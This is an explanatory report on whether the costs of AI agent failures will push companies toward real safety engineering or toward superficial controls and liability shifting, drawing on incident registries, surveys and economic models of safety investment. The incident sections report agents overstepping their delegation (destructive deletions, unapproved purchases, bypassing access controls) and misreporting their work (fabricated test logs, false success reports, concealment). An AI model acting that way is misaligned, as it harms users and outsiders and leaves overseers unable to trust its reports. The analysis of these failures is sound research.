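# Will commercial failures of AI agents push the industry toward safety or toward cutting corners?

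## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, calling other services or spending money. Companies use agents to write code, answer support requests, update records and place orders. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Agents used in business also delete databases, cause outages and run up bills, often with no attacker involved. Such an event is a commercial failure if it makes the company using the agent, the company selling it or their customers lose money, data or service. People who study AI make opposite predictions about how companies will respond to these losses.

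The optimistic prediction is that failures cost money, so firms will pay to prevent them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field in safety, while Cruise moved more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause the commercial results. That seems right, but much of Cruise's trouble came from losing its licence, and most companies that use a billing or coding agent face no regulator with comparable power to stop them. There is also some sign of pressure from buyers. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat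 and steal* reported in August 2026 that agents' misbehaviour was putting off users.

On the pessimistic prediction, a firm will do whatever ends the complaint for the least money, which is sometimes a repair but may equally be an apology, a credit on the bill or a new clause in the contract. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect this. Private companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list industries that raced to the bottom on safety, among them steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They argue that this happened because companies could push the consequences of poor safety onto others, and because buyers and workers could not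 easily judge how safe anything was.

So both predictions make much the same assumption, that a firm tries to keep its own costs down. They differ on whether preventing failures is the cheapest way to do that, which depends on who ends up paying for failures and on what buyers can see.

### Agents and the parties around them

Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through users who act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly. For example, if a chatbot invents a discount, the harm comes when a customer believes it and buys a ticket, but an agent with access to the payment system can pay out the invented discount itself. Bengio and colleagues add that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent causes damage.

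In an AI agent, software around the model gives it a task, background information and a list of tools. The model produces a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The damage a bad request can do therefore depends on what the tools can access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, makes permissions a central concern for this reason. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

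A single agent usually involves several parties. The model provider trains the AI model and sells access to it. A tool vendor builds the agent product around that model, or the connections through which the agent acts. An infrastructure host runs the servers, databases or payment systems that the agent touches. The deployer uses the agent and gives it access to those systems. The remaining parties are the deployer's customers and outsiders who have no contract with anyone in the chain. One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent. But most vendors build on another company's model, and Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

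This division of labour matters because no party sees the whole system. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of the product, and that a business deploying an agent cannot inspect how the model behaves.

Outsiders are easy to forget because they rarely appear in anyone's accounts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user got the bookings without having explicitly approved any of this.

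### Three responses to one failure

An imaginary online shoe shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refunds a month, worth $50 each on average. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and instructs a payment service to return the money. When the payment service is slow to confirm, the agent sometimes sends the instruction again, and the customer receives the money twice. This happens 100 times a month, which costs the shop $5,000.

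The shop could attach a unique number to each refund and have the payment service ignore any second instruction with the same number. It could also cap the total refund at the price of the order. Together, these changes would prevent almost all double payments. They are examples of safety engineering, which means changing a product or system so that a class of failure becomes rarer or less damaging, whether or not anyone is watching.

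Alternatively, the shop could instruct the agent never to refund an order twice. This would do little, because the agent has no record that the first payment went through. Or the shop could require an employee to approve every refund, but the employee would have more than 300 to approve each day and would see the same incomplete record as the agent. Suppose double payments fall from 100 a month to 95. The shop can still tell an auditor that a human reviews refunds. A superficial control is a measure like this, which satisfies a customer, auditor or lawyer but barely changes the failure rate.

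The shop's last option is to leave the agent as it is and change who pays. It could write terms that require shoppers to return any overpayment within two weeks, blame the tool vendor and demand compensation, or insure against the loss, but there would still be 100 double payments a month. Liability shifting means moving the cost of a failure to another party by contract, blame or insurance, without making the failure less likely.

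The last part of that definition matters because moving a cost can sometimes lead to a repair. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the legal theory of the least-cost avoider, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Users of an agent are often badly placed to do so, since they may be unable to detect a defect or to change the agent if they find one. If the shop's contract made the payment service bear the cost of duplicates, and the service then began to reject them, the transfer would have led to safety engineering. A measure's category therefore depends on its effect on failures. A human approval step can likewise be a real safeguard if it covers only the few largest refunds and the reviewer can see the payment records.

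### How to tell them apart

We can sort these cases by asking whether the change makes a type of failure rarer or smaller, whether it works without anyone having to watch for problems, and whether it protects customers who did not ask for it.

The first question covers the size of errors as well as their rate because the rate will probably not reach zero. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems had become generally more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods yet gave the high reliability that critical uses require. A cap on refunds counts as an improvement because it makes the remaining errors cheaper, even though it does not make the agent more accurate.

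The question about vigilance has a precedent in medicine, where researchers grade the recommendations made after an accident by how strong they are likely to be. *Our first review*, a study of accident investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, found that most recommendations were weak, typically re-educating the staff involved or sharing the incident at a department meeting. Such measures are meant to change people's behaviour, but they leave the underlying cause in place. After one patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, the investigators cited unclear communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. They recommended telling other staff about the incident, but did not establish how the communication had failed.

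A larger analysis, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, covered 300 investigations and 1,006 recommendations. Strong measures made up 6% of the classifications, medium ones 51% and weak ones 43%. Only a fifth of the investigations contained at least one strong recommendation. The grades are based on the type of measure, not its results, so some of the weak ones may have worked. Hospitals also differ from software companies in many ways. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that an organisation will remove the cause of a serious failure after investigating it.

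Whether a change protects customers who did not ask for it depends on who makes it. A shop that repairs its own agent protects all its shoppers. A payment service or tool vendor serves many shops, and can either protect all of them or offer a setting that the careful ones will find. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer protections as optional modules, while consumer products tend to have them built in.

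| Response to the double refunds | Fewer or smaller failures? | Works without vigilance? | Protects customers who did not ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service rejects duplicates for every shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment service offers the same check as an optional setting | Yes, where a shop turns it on | Yes | No |
| Shop employee approves every refund | Slightly | No | Yes, but weakly |
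| Shop's terms make shoppers repay | No | Does not apply | No |

The first two rows are both safety engineering, but they differ in how many people benefit. That difference can be large if the shops that most need the check are also the least likely to look for it.

Some terms from economics and computer security help explain why a firm might choose one row over another. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it, as when the gym customer lost a place on the waiting list.

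Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can find out. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety information across the 30 agents in their index and found nothing public for 135 of those pieces.

A safe default is a protective setting that is on unless the customer turns it off. For example, agents in HubSpot's Breeze need approval for their actions unless the business configures them otherwise.

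Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access needed for the task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person making the request.

### From failure to change

A failure makes agents safer only if three things happen, any of which can fail to: the failure costs some firm money, the cost leads that firm to make a decision, and the decision produces a change that works.

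Some failures are obvious, such as an agent's deletion of data belonging to the software company PocketOS, but others never appear as a cost in the accounts of the firm that could prevent them. If the shoe shop's agent also turns down 100 valid refund requests a month, the sums are the same as for the double payments, but the shop keeps the $5,000. It will hear about the error only from shoppers who complain, and some will give up instead. A firm guided by its own losses will fix the double payments long before it fixes the refused refunds.

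A failure can be hard to trace to its source even when everybody knows it happened. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment approval process split among several agents. When a wrong payment goes out, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it difficult to tell which component or design choice was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor think that how easily failures can be traced helps explain why market pressure worked better on transport than on social media. A crash can be tied to a product and damages its maker's reputation at once, whereas researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds have caused. Agents will probably produce some failures that are easy to trace and others that are not.

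Even a firm that bears the cost of a failure may not invest in preventing it. The shop that loses $5,000 a month will not spend $500,000 on a repair, and a payment service that could make the repair cheaply may have no reason to if the shop absorbs the loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows with a formal model that the upstream company may underinvest for this reason. Firms may also spend their effort arguing over who should pay. In late 2025 an interviewee told Fortune (2025) that serious agent failures were coming, and that they would force uncomfortable conversations about liability and probably bring more regulation. The cost might then fall on the party best able to prevent the failure, or on the party with the weakest legal representation.

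Even a firm that has decided to spend money on preventing agent failures can buy the wrong product. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, warns that good monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and it leaves open whether market incentives will support it. Cheaper products are available. The Economist describes startups that sell evaluations of agents, control systems with a kill switch, and agent identities that help to determine who is liable when an agent goes wrong. An evaluation prevents failures only if someone acts on the result. A kill switch limits the damage only if a person or another program notices the failure in time to use it. An agent identity may be useful in a dispute, but on its own it would not prevent failures such as double refunds.

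## What incident records show about agent failures

A failure can push a company toward safety only if somebody notices it. During 2026, researchers and security companies published several collections of agent failures compiled from news stories, bug reports and vendors' disclosures. These collections are good evidence of what goes wrong, but not of how often it happens.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, after duplicates were merged, of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The records come from a search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and legal records. The registry separates events in which a real party suffered a consequence, which it calls realized harm, from those in which someone only showed that harm was possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted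 email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Nobody documented a customer losing data this way, so the case counts as a demonstration.

In 336 of the records a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. Most of the others come from people who look for weaknesses and publish them. The counts of Kumar and colleagues break down as follows:

| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
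|---|---|---|
| Someone disclosed a weakness in a product | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack or failure | 78 | 1 |
| Someone attacked, or tried to attack, in real use | 56 | 44 |
| The agent failed with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

### Harm without an attacker

No-adversary failures make up 11% of these records but 42% of the realized harm. Across the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues count 92 no-adversary failures, 87 of which did harm. The 92 include 44 failures of physical machines that do not use generative AI and ten cases in which the agent was not the one that acted. The closer figure for the software agents that businesses now buy is 34 harmful cases out of 38.

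*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which checked reports against their most detailed sources, found an even larger role for ordinary mistakes. The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and kept the 199 that they could verify and in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of these, 72 did harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary. These shares are not directly comparable with the registry's because the two teams used different inclusion rules, but both datasets suggest that the failures researchers demonstrate differ from the ones companies suffer.

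The most common harm in real use was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 cases. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy. In another 21 it took a drastic action where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.

The security company Cyera published the largest count of incidents with no attacker. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) used a language model to sort 7,246 incident records from September 2023 to May 2026. They then reviewed the results by hand and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. They found no attacker in 188 of them. They classified 137 cases as real-world damage, and nearly half of those were deletions of data or code.

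These numbers need some caution, partly because Cyera sells data security products and gains if companies worry about agents. The post also gives two sets of subtotals for the 137 cases. Its chart shows 69 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 29 cases of hidden corruption and 10 of financial harm, while its text gives 65, 30, 23 and 19. Deletion is the largest category in both, but the count for financial harm is nearly twice as high in the text. The three main categories add up to 218 rather than 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain whether a case can fall into more than one.

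Reports of agent failures that involve no attacker have grown quickly. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a jump starting in December. Wang, Alam and colleagues counted 13 non-adversarial incidents in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while adversarial incidents rose only from 50 to 59. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the jump to companies letting coding agents work unattended. That is plausible, but they do not know how many agents were running in either period, so the rise could also come from many more companies using agents, even if each agent fails less often.

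### What agents were doing when they failed

The most detailed evidence concerns coding agents, because their users report problems in public. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gathered 16,586 issues (problem reports posted by users) from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and harmless bugs, which left 547 safety failures. All of these occurred when developers asked for routine work, and none required a malicious user.

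Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for over 65% of the cases. That may partly reflect how often developers ask for these tasks, and Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their data cannot give a failure rate for each task. Severity is more informative than these counts, with about two thirds of the reported failures in bug fixing and in setup rated high or critical, while more than half of those in documentation and optimization were rated lower. An agent that fixes a bug or configures a server has to change code or settings, so its errors can do more damage.

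Across all tasks, Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical. High means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and critical means immediate and irreversible. Of all the failures, 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data, 101 involved a security breach and 48 cost money directly, with some failures counted in more than one group. The most common faults were breaking an explicit instruction or constraint (221 cases), carrying out destructive operations (134) and getting around access controls (100). A shop owner who only tells an agent not to refund an order twice is relying on the kind of safeguard that failed most often in this sample.

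A broader collection of incidents supports the point that agents often do more than people asked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and sorted them into 12 types of breakdown between an agent and the people around it. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some.

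This study uses a broad definition of an agent, however. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classed 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved at each step, and many of those concern chatbots. Only 242 involved an agent that took the lead. All 12 types occurred in both groups, but when the agent had more autonomy, the person tended to learn of the problem after the action was complete. The same model can therefore cause a nuisance in one deployment and an irreversible loss in another, depending on how much the deployer lets it do between checks.

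Some agents exceed their task and also try to hide it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, found 18 of these in its own capability evaluations. Another 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide what it had done, and in five it acted in ways that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

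METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and its catalogue includes only the most interesting examples from those tests. The catalogue is therefore evidence that such behaviour occurs, but little evidence of how often. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

### Why the counts do not give a failure rate

These collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because none of them includes a count of the tasks that went well, and nobody outside the vendors could count them. If a catalogue lists 100 deleted databases, they may have occurred in 10,000 agent tasks or in 10 billion.

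The share of harmful records cannot be used as a rate, because it depends on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues found 81 harmful records among the registry's 336, or 24%. When they removed the largest source, an independent security research site called Embrace the Red, the share rose to 31% (81 of 261), because none of the site's 75 records involved realized harm. When they removed the ten largest sources, it rose to 40% (67 of 166), because those sources had supplied 170 records, about half the total, but only 14 of the harmful ones.

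The share rose to 40% because the calculation excludes the busiest publishers, which mostly report weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. This is still not a corrected estimate, since the remaining sources are more likely to write about an agent when something has gone wrong. Selective reporting also undermines comparisons between products. The registry has a higher share of realized harm for fully autonomous agents (54%) than for those that need approval (8%), but the second group contains hardly any incidents from real use, so the difference does not measure the effect of approval.

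Disclosure is also selective in ways that removing a source from the data cannot reveal. A vendor that reports its problems openly will look worse than one that keeps quiet, and companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. Al Hasan and Biswas's cases were concentrated in a few tools, such as Claude Code, which they attribute to the tools' popularity and busy issue pages. Failures that a bank or hospital resolves internally usually never become public.

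Adding the collections together would not help, because some incidents would be counted more than once. Halamish and Tokarev drew on the AI Incident Database, as did Wang, Zhu and colleagues, and the Replit agent's deletion of a database appears in most of these studies. But the sources overlap too little to suggest that they are complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries with "agent" in the title to 16 such entries in the AI Incident Database, and only six incidents were in both.

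Individual reports can be wrong too. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two records outright. In one, a news outlet had reported that an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts attempts as well as failures. It analysed 20,574 coding sessions from logs that developers had made public, using a language model to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It confirmed 16,118 such episodes. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard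 to reverse.

In the GitHub complaints, by contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of 547 cases, or 27%, as critical. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, but most of it is probably selection, since developers rarely file a public complaint about an error they corrected in a minute. The figure of 11 is also rough, because the language model's severity ratings matched those of experts only 64% of the time when Tang and colleagues checked them. And the study cannot include failures that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment.

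Tang and colleagues also found that the number of problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Reports of serious incidents rose over much of the same period. Both trends can be real. If agents become half as likely to fail at a task but companies give them ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many failures. Total losses and the pressure on companies to respond can therefore grow even as the agents improve.

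### How much the failures cost

Incident records seldom include the amount of money lost. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources gave enough detail. The available totals come from surveys paid for by companies that generally sell help with agent failures.

EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries and reported that 99% of their organisations had lost money from AI-related risks, that 64% had lost more than $1 million, and that the average loss was about $4.4 million. EY sells advice on managing AI, and its figures cover far more than agents, so a company could report a large loss without ever having used one. According to Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025), the most common risks were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased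 outputs (53%).

WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, surveyed 300 senior leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In July 2026 it announced that 43% had incurred $2 million or more in costs from AI-related security incidents over the past year (WitnessAI, 2026). SecurityBrief reported that 21% put their worst single incident at $1 million or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the firms reached $2 million through several incidents that each cost less than $1 million. That is possible, but the figures are executives' estimates rather than audited losses, and they again cover more than agent failures.

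In the survey closest to the subject, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, questioned 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for a report commissioned by the security company Token Security. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* states that 61% of the organisations that reported agent incidents had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. The survey gives no amounts for these losses. The percentages leave out organisations with no incidents, so they do not show what share of all companies lost money.

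In its *2026 Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), IBM, which also sells security products, puts the average loss at $5.89 million for breaches in which attackers planted instructions for an AI system to follow. Cybersecurity Dive notes that all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach. IBM defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications, which excludes cases where a company's own agent deletes its database.

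Some firms have probably lost millions of dollars to AI-related incidents. But no survey here isolates the cost of agent failures that involved no adversary, so a firm deciding how much to spend on preventing them has to rely mostly on its own experience. Even that experience may be incomplete, because a firm cannot count the failures of agents it does not know it has. In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 70% of respondents were using or piloting agents, but only 18% of those had a formal inventory in which security staff had approved every agent.

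### Visible and hidden failures

A failure is visible if the party that suffers it soon notices and can connect it to the agent, and hidden if the agent's work looks successful. Deleted databases and outages are visible because something stops working, while fabricated records and false reports of success are hidden, sometimes permanently. Overspending falls in between because it appears on an invoice, but somebody has to read it. In one of the GitHub cases, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

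| Failure | When someone is likely to notice | What it takes to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | Within minutes or hours | The command in the log, and the access that allowed it |
| Outage | Almost at once | The record of recent changes |
| Overspending | When someone reads the bill | Billing records matched to the agent's actions |
| False report of success | When later work fails, if it does | A comparison of the report with the files or test results |
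| Fabricated records | Perhaps never | A check of the records against an independent source |

The causes of visible failures can also be cheap to trace. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents on isolated systems, in 108 versions that cost $3.28 each to build. They paired nearly every version with a control that differed only in the supposed cause. To recreate the Replit deletion, they had the agent fix a bug in a project whose tests wiped the live database. Current models destroyed the live data in about half the runs of this version, and in none of the runs of the control, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the incidents, agents built on five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the supposed cause present and in at most 1% of runs without it.

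These percentages come from situations built around a known hazard, so they are not failure rates for everyday use. Rebuilding an incident also shows only that a cause could have produced the failure, not that it did. Establishing the actual cause requires records that the public rarely sees. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reporting to incident databases is voluntary and usually leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. They recommend that companies keep activity logs and give investigators access to them. Still, a deployer who has lost a database knows what happened and roughly when, and can demand an explanation from the vendor.

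Hidden failures are common in the studies that can look for them. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled 86 of their 547 cases as deception, meaning that the agent described an action it had not taken. They recorded fabricated evidence, such as invented test logs, in 53 cases and false assurance about unsafe work in 50, though one case can carry more than one of these labels. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents misreported the state of their own work in 22.6% of the episodes. These counts include only failures that a user eventually caught, and Halamish and Tokarev accept that their own count of hidden failures is almost certainly too low for this reason.

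False reports are harder to notice and harder to explain. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the log in 48% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, compared with 27% of episodes overall. The log may show that the agent said a test had passed when it had not, but not whether the agent misread the output, never ran the test or ran it on the wrong files, each of which would need a different fix.

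This difference limits which failures customers can punish. A customer who loses a database can ask for a refund, warn other buyers or move to a rival, and the rival can advertise that its agent asks before deleting anything. A customer with 50 invented entries among 10,000 genuine ones will probably do none of these things. Customers also can't easily tell before buying which of two agents invents fewer entries, so a vendor that spends money on reducing them may gain no sales.

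The mix of failures may already be shifting. In the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, faulty code made up a shrinking share of failures over time, while violated instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share. The overall failure rate was falling, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what is easy to measure, such as whether code passes its tests, more than honest reporting. Customer complaints would also push developers to focus on code, since customers can't complain about false reports they haven't discovered.

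Companies can detect hidden failures, but they have to pay for the monitoring. None of the agents in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Only 49% of the agent-using organisations in the WitnessAI survey had continuous monitoring. For the rest, a fabricated record has no consequences until someone relies on it, and that person may be a customer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which the coding agent of Lovable, an app-building company, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The error went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

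## How much a profit-seeking firm spends on preventing failures

A company that notices its agents' failures still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. Economists treat this as a trade-off between the losses from failures and the cost of prevention. A firm that wants the highest profit keeps spending until the next dollar of prevention would reduce losses by less than a dollar.

### A model with two costs

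Suppose a firm chooses an amount of safety effort, k, such as hours of testing. Each unit costs c, so the firm spends ck. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is L/k, where L is the expected loss with one unit of effort. Doubling the effort therefore halves the expected loss. The firm wants to minimize the total cost, L/k + ck.

An extra unit of effort costs c and reduces the expected loss by about L/k². The firm stops adding effort when these are equal, at k = √(L/c).

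If L is $1,000,000 a year and c is $100, the firm chooses 100 units of effort. It spends $10,000 on prevention and still expects to lose $10,000 a year. The second unit of effort saves $500,000, but the 100th saves only $101, and the 101st would save $99, less than it costs. So even a firm that pays for every failure will knowingly allow some.

Suppose the firm bears only a quarter of the loss and its customers bear the rest. It acts as if L were $250,000 and chooses 50 units of effort. The loss to everyone doubles to $20,000, and the total cost, including prevention, rises from $20,000 to $25,000, but the firm's own costs fall from $20,000 to $10,000.

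| Share of the loss the firm bears | Effort | Spending on prevention | Remaining loss to everyone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| A quarter | 50 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| One hundredth | 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

A firm's effort to prevent failures varies with the square root of its share of the loss, so effort falls more slowly than the share. A firm that bears half the loss still makes 71% of the effort it would make if it bore all of it. Effort becomes very low only when the firm bears almost none of the loss, so it depends a good deal on how contracts and courts divide the losses from agents.

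If the firm in the model gives its agents four times as much work, L rises to $4,000,000. The firm doubles its effort, since each repair now protects more tasks. The loss per task halves, but with four times as many tasks, the total remaining loss doubles to $20,000.

Spending is also a poor measure of safety, because a firm can become safer while spending less. If better tools cut the cost of a unit of effort from $100 to $25, the firm in the first example will double its effort to 200 units, and its spending and remaining loss will both fall to $5,000.

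### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

The best-known model of this kind comes from computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) analyzes how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. The firm knows what a breach would cost, how likely an attack is and how likely it is to succeed. It can't prevent attacks, but it can spend money to make them less likely to succeed. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces this likelihood by less than the one before and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. They also assume that the firm cares only about its average result, not how much the result varies. They exclude catastrophic losses because this last assumption would be unrealistic for such losses.

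Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves that link spending to the chance that an attack succeeds. If that chance is v without extra spending, spending z more changes it to v/(αz + 1)^β in one family and v^(αz + 1) in the other, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families, a firm maximizes profit by spending no more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the extra protection.

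That figure is a ceiling, and the best amount is often far lower. The L/k example corresponds to the first family with β equal to 1, for which the ceiling is 25%, but the firm in that example spends only about 1% of the initial $1,000,000 because its effort is so productive. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where spending is less productive, a firm that expects to lose $400,000 should spend $100,000, and one that expects to lose $200,000 should spend about $41,000. A firm that expects to lose $100,000 should spend nothing, because even the first dollar of protection would save no more than a dollar.

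In the second family, firms may also do best to spend nothing more on protecting their most vulnerable systems. In one example, extra protection stops being worthwhile once an attack has more than about a 70% chance of success. A company whose agent constantly fails at some task may likewise find that no repair is worth the money, but unlike the firm in the model, it can stop giving the agent that task.

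The ceiling does not apply to every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves for which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, and nearly 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. More spending remains worthwhile on these curves because a finite sum can remove almost all of the risk. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on the model, cites a later proof that the 37% limit holds for log-convex curves, on which each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

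Many repairs to agents don't fit that description. The payment service in the shoe shop example either rejects duplicate refunds or it doesn't, and half a repair may prevent nothing. If the whole repair costs $90,000 and would prevent $100,000 in expected losses, a firm that bears those losses should pay for it, even at 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result depends on there being no such fixed costs. Managers who treat 37% as a general rule could reject repairs that would save more than they cost.

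Another reason the model suits accidents better than attacks is that it holds the threat constant, whereas real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also makes rational choices, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. A constant threat is a more reasonable assumption for an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake, because it isn't searching for the least protected one.

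The ceiling covers only the firm's own losses. Gordon and several co-authors later added losses to outsiders. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the best amount of spending for society exceeds the best amount for the firm by at most 37% of those outside losses. A firm that ignores outsiders has no reason to spend the additional amount.

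### One model provider and several competing firms

Tsoy divides the choice of safety effort between a provider that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The companies make their decisions in this order:

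1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety to add, for example by training the model further on its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand then sets the prices.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, because each company takes the later steps into account. In the last step, a firm with lower accident costs can sell more. In the third step, the firm weighs that gain against the price of safety. In the simplest version of the formula, it aims for a safety level of √(Ab/λ), where b is the accident cost that safety work can reduce, λ is the price of a unit of safety, and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs. This is the same square root as before, with Ab in place of L and λ in place of c. Safety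 the provider has already supplied counts toward the target, so the firm adds only the difference.

Competition affects spending on safety in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents takes some customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But when there are more competitors, each firm sells less, so a given reduction in accident costs applies to fewer sales and is worth less to the firm.

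Putting numbers into Tsoy's formulas shows both effects. Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the safety level halves the accident cost. With two firms in the market, each aims for a safety level 15% above the one that is best for industry profit. With ten firms, each aims for double the level that is best for industry profit. But each of the ten firms still aims for a level a third lower than each of the two did, because the level that is best for industry profit is so much lower with ten firms.

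Adding competitors lowers safety only up to a point. The provider's work on the model benefits every firm that uses it, so the provider has more reason to do that work as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, the provider does so much that the firms add nothing themselves, and total safety begins to rise.

The comparison measures competing firms' safety spending against what is best for the industry's owners, so it doesn't show that they spend too much overall. Tsoy also calculates the level of spending that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefits from the products. In the numerical example, firms spend less than that when there are fewer than seven of them. Even this broader measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

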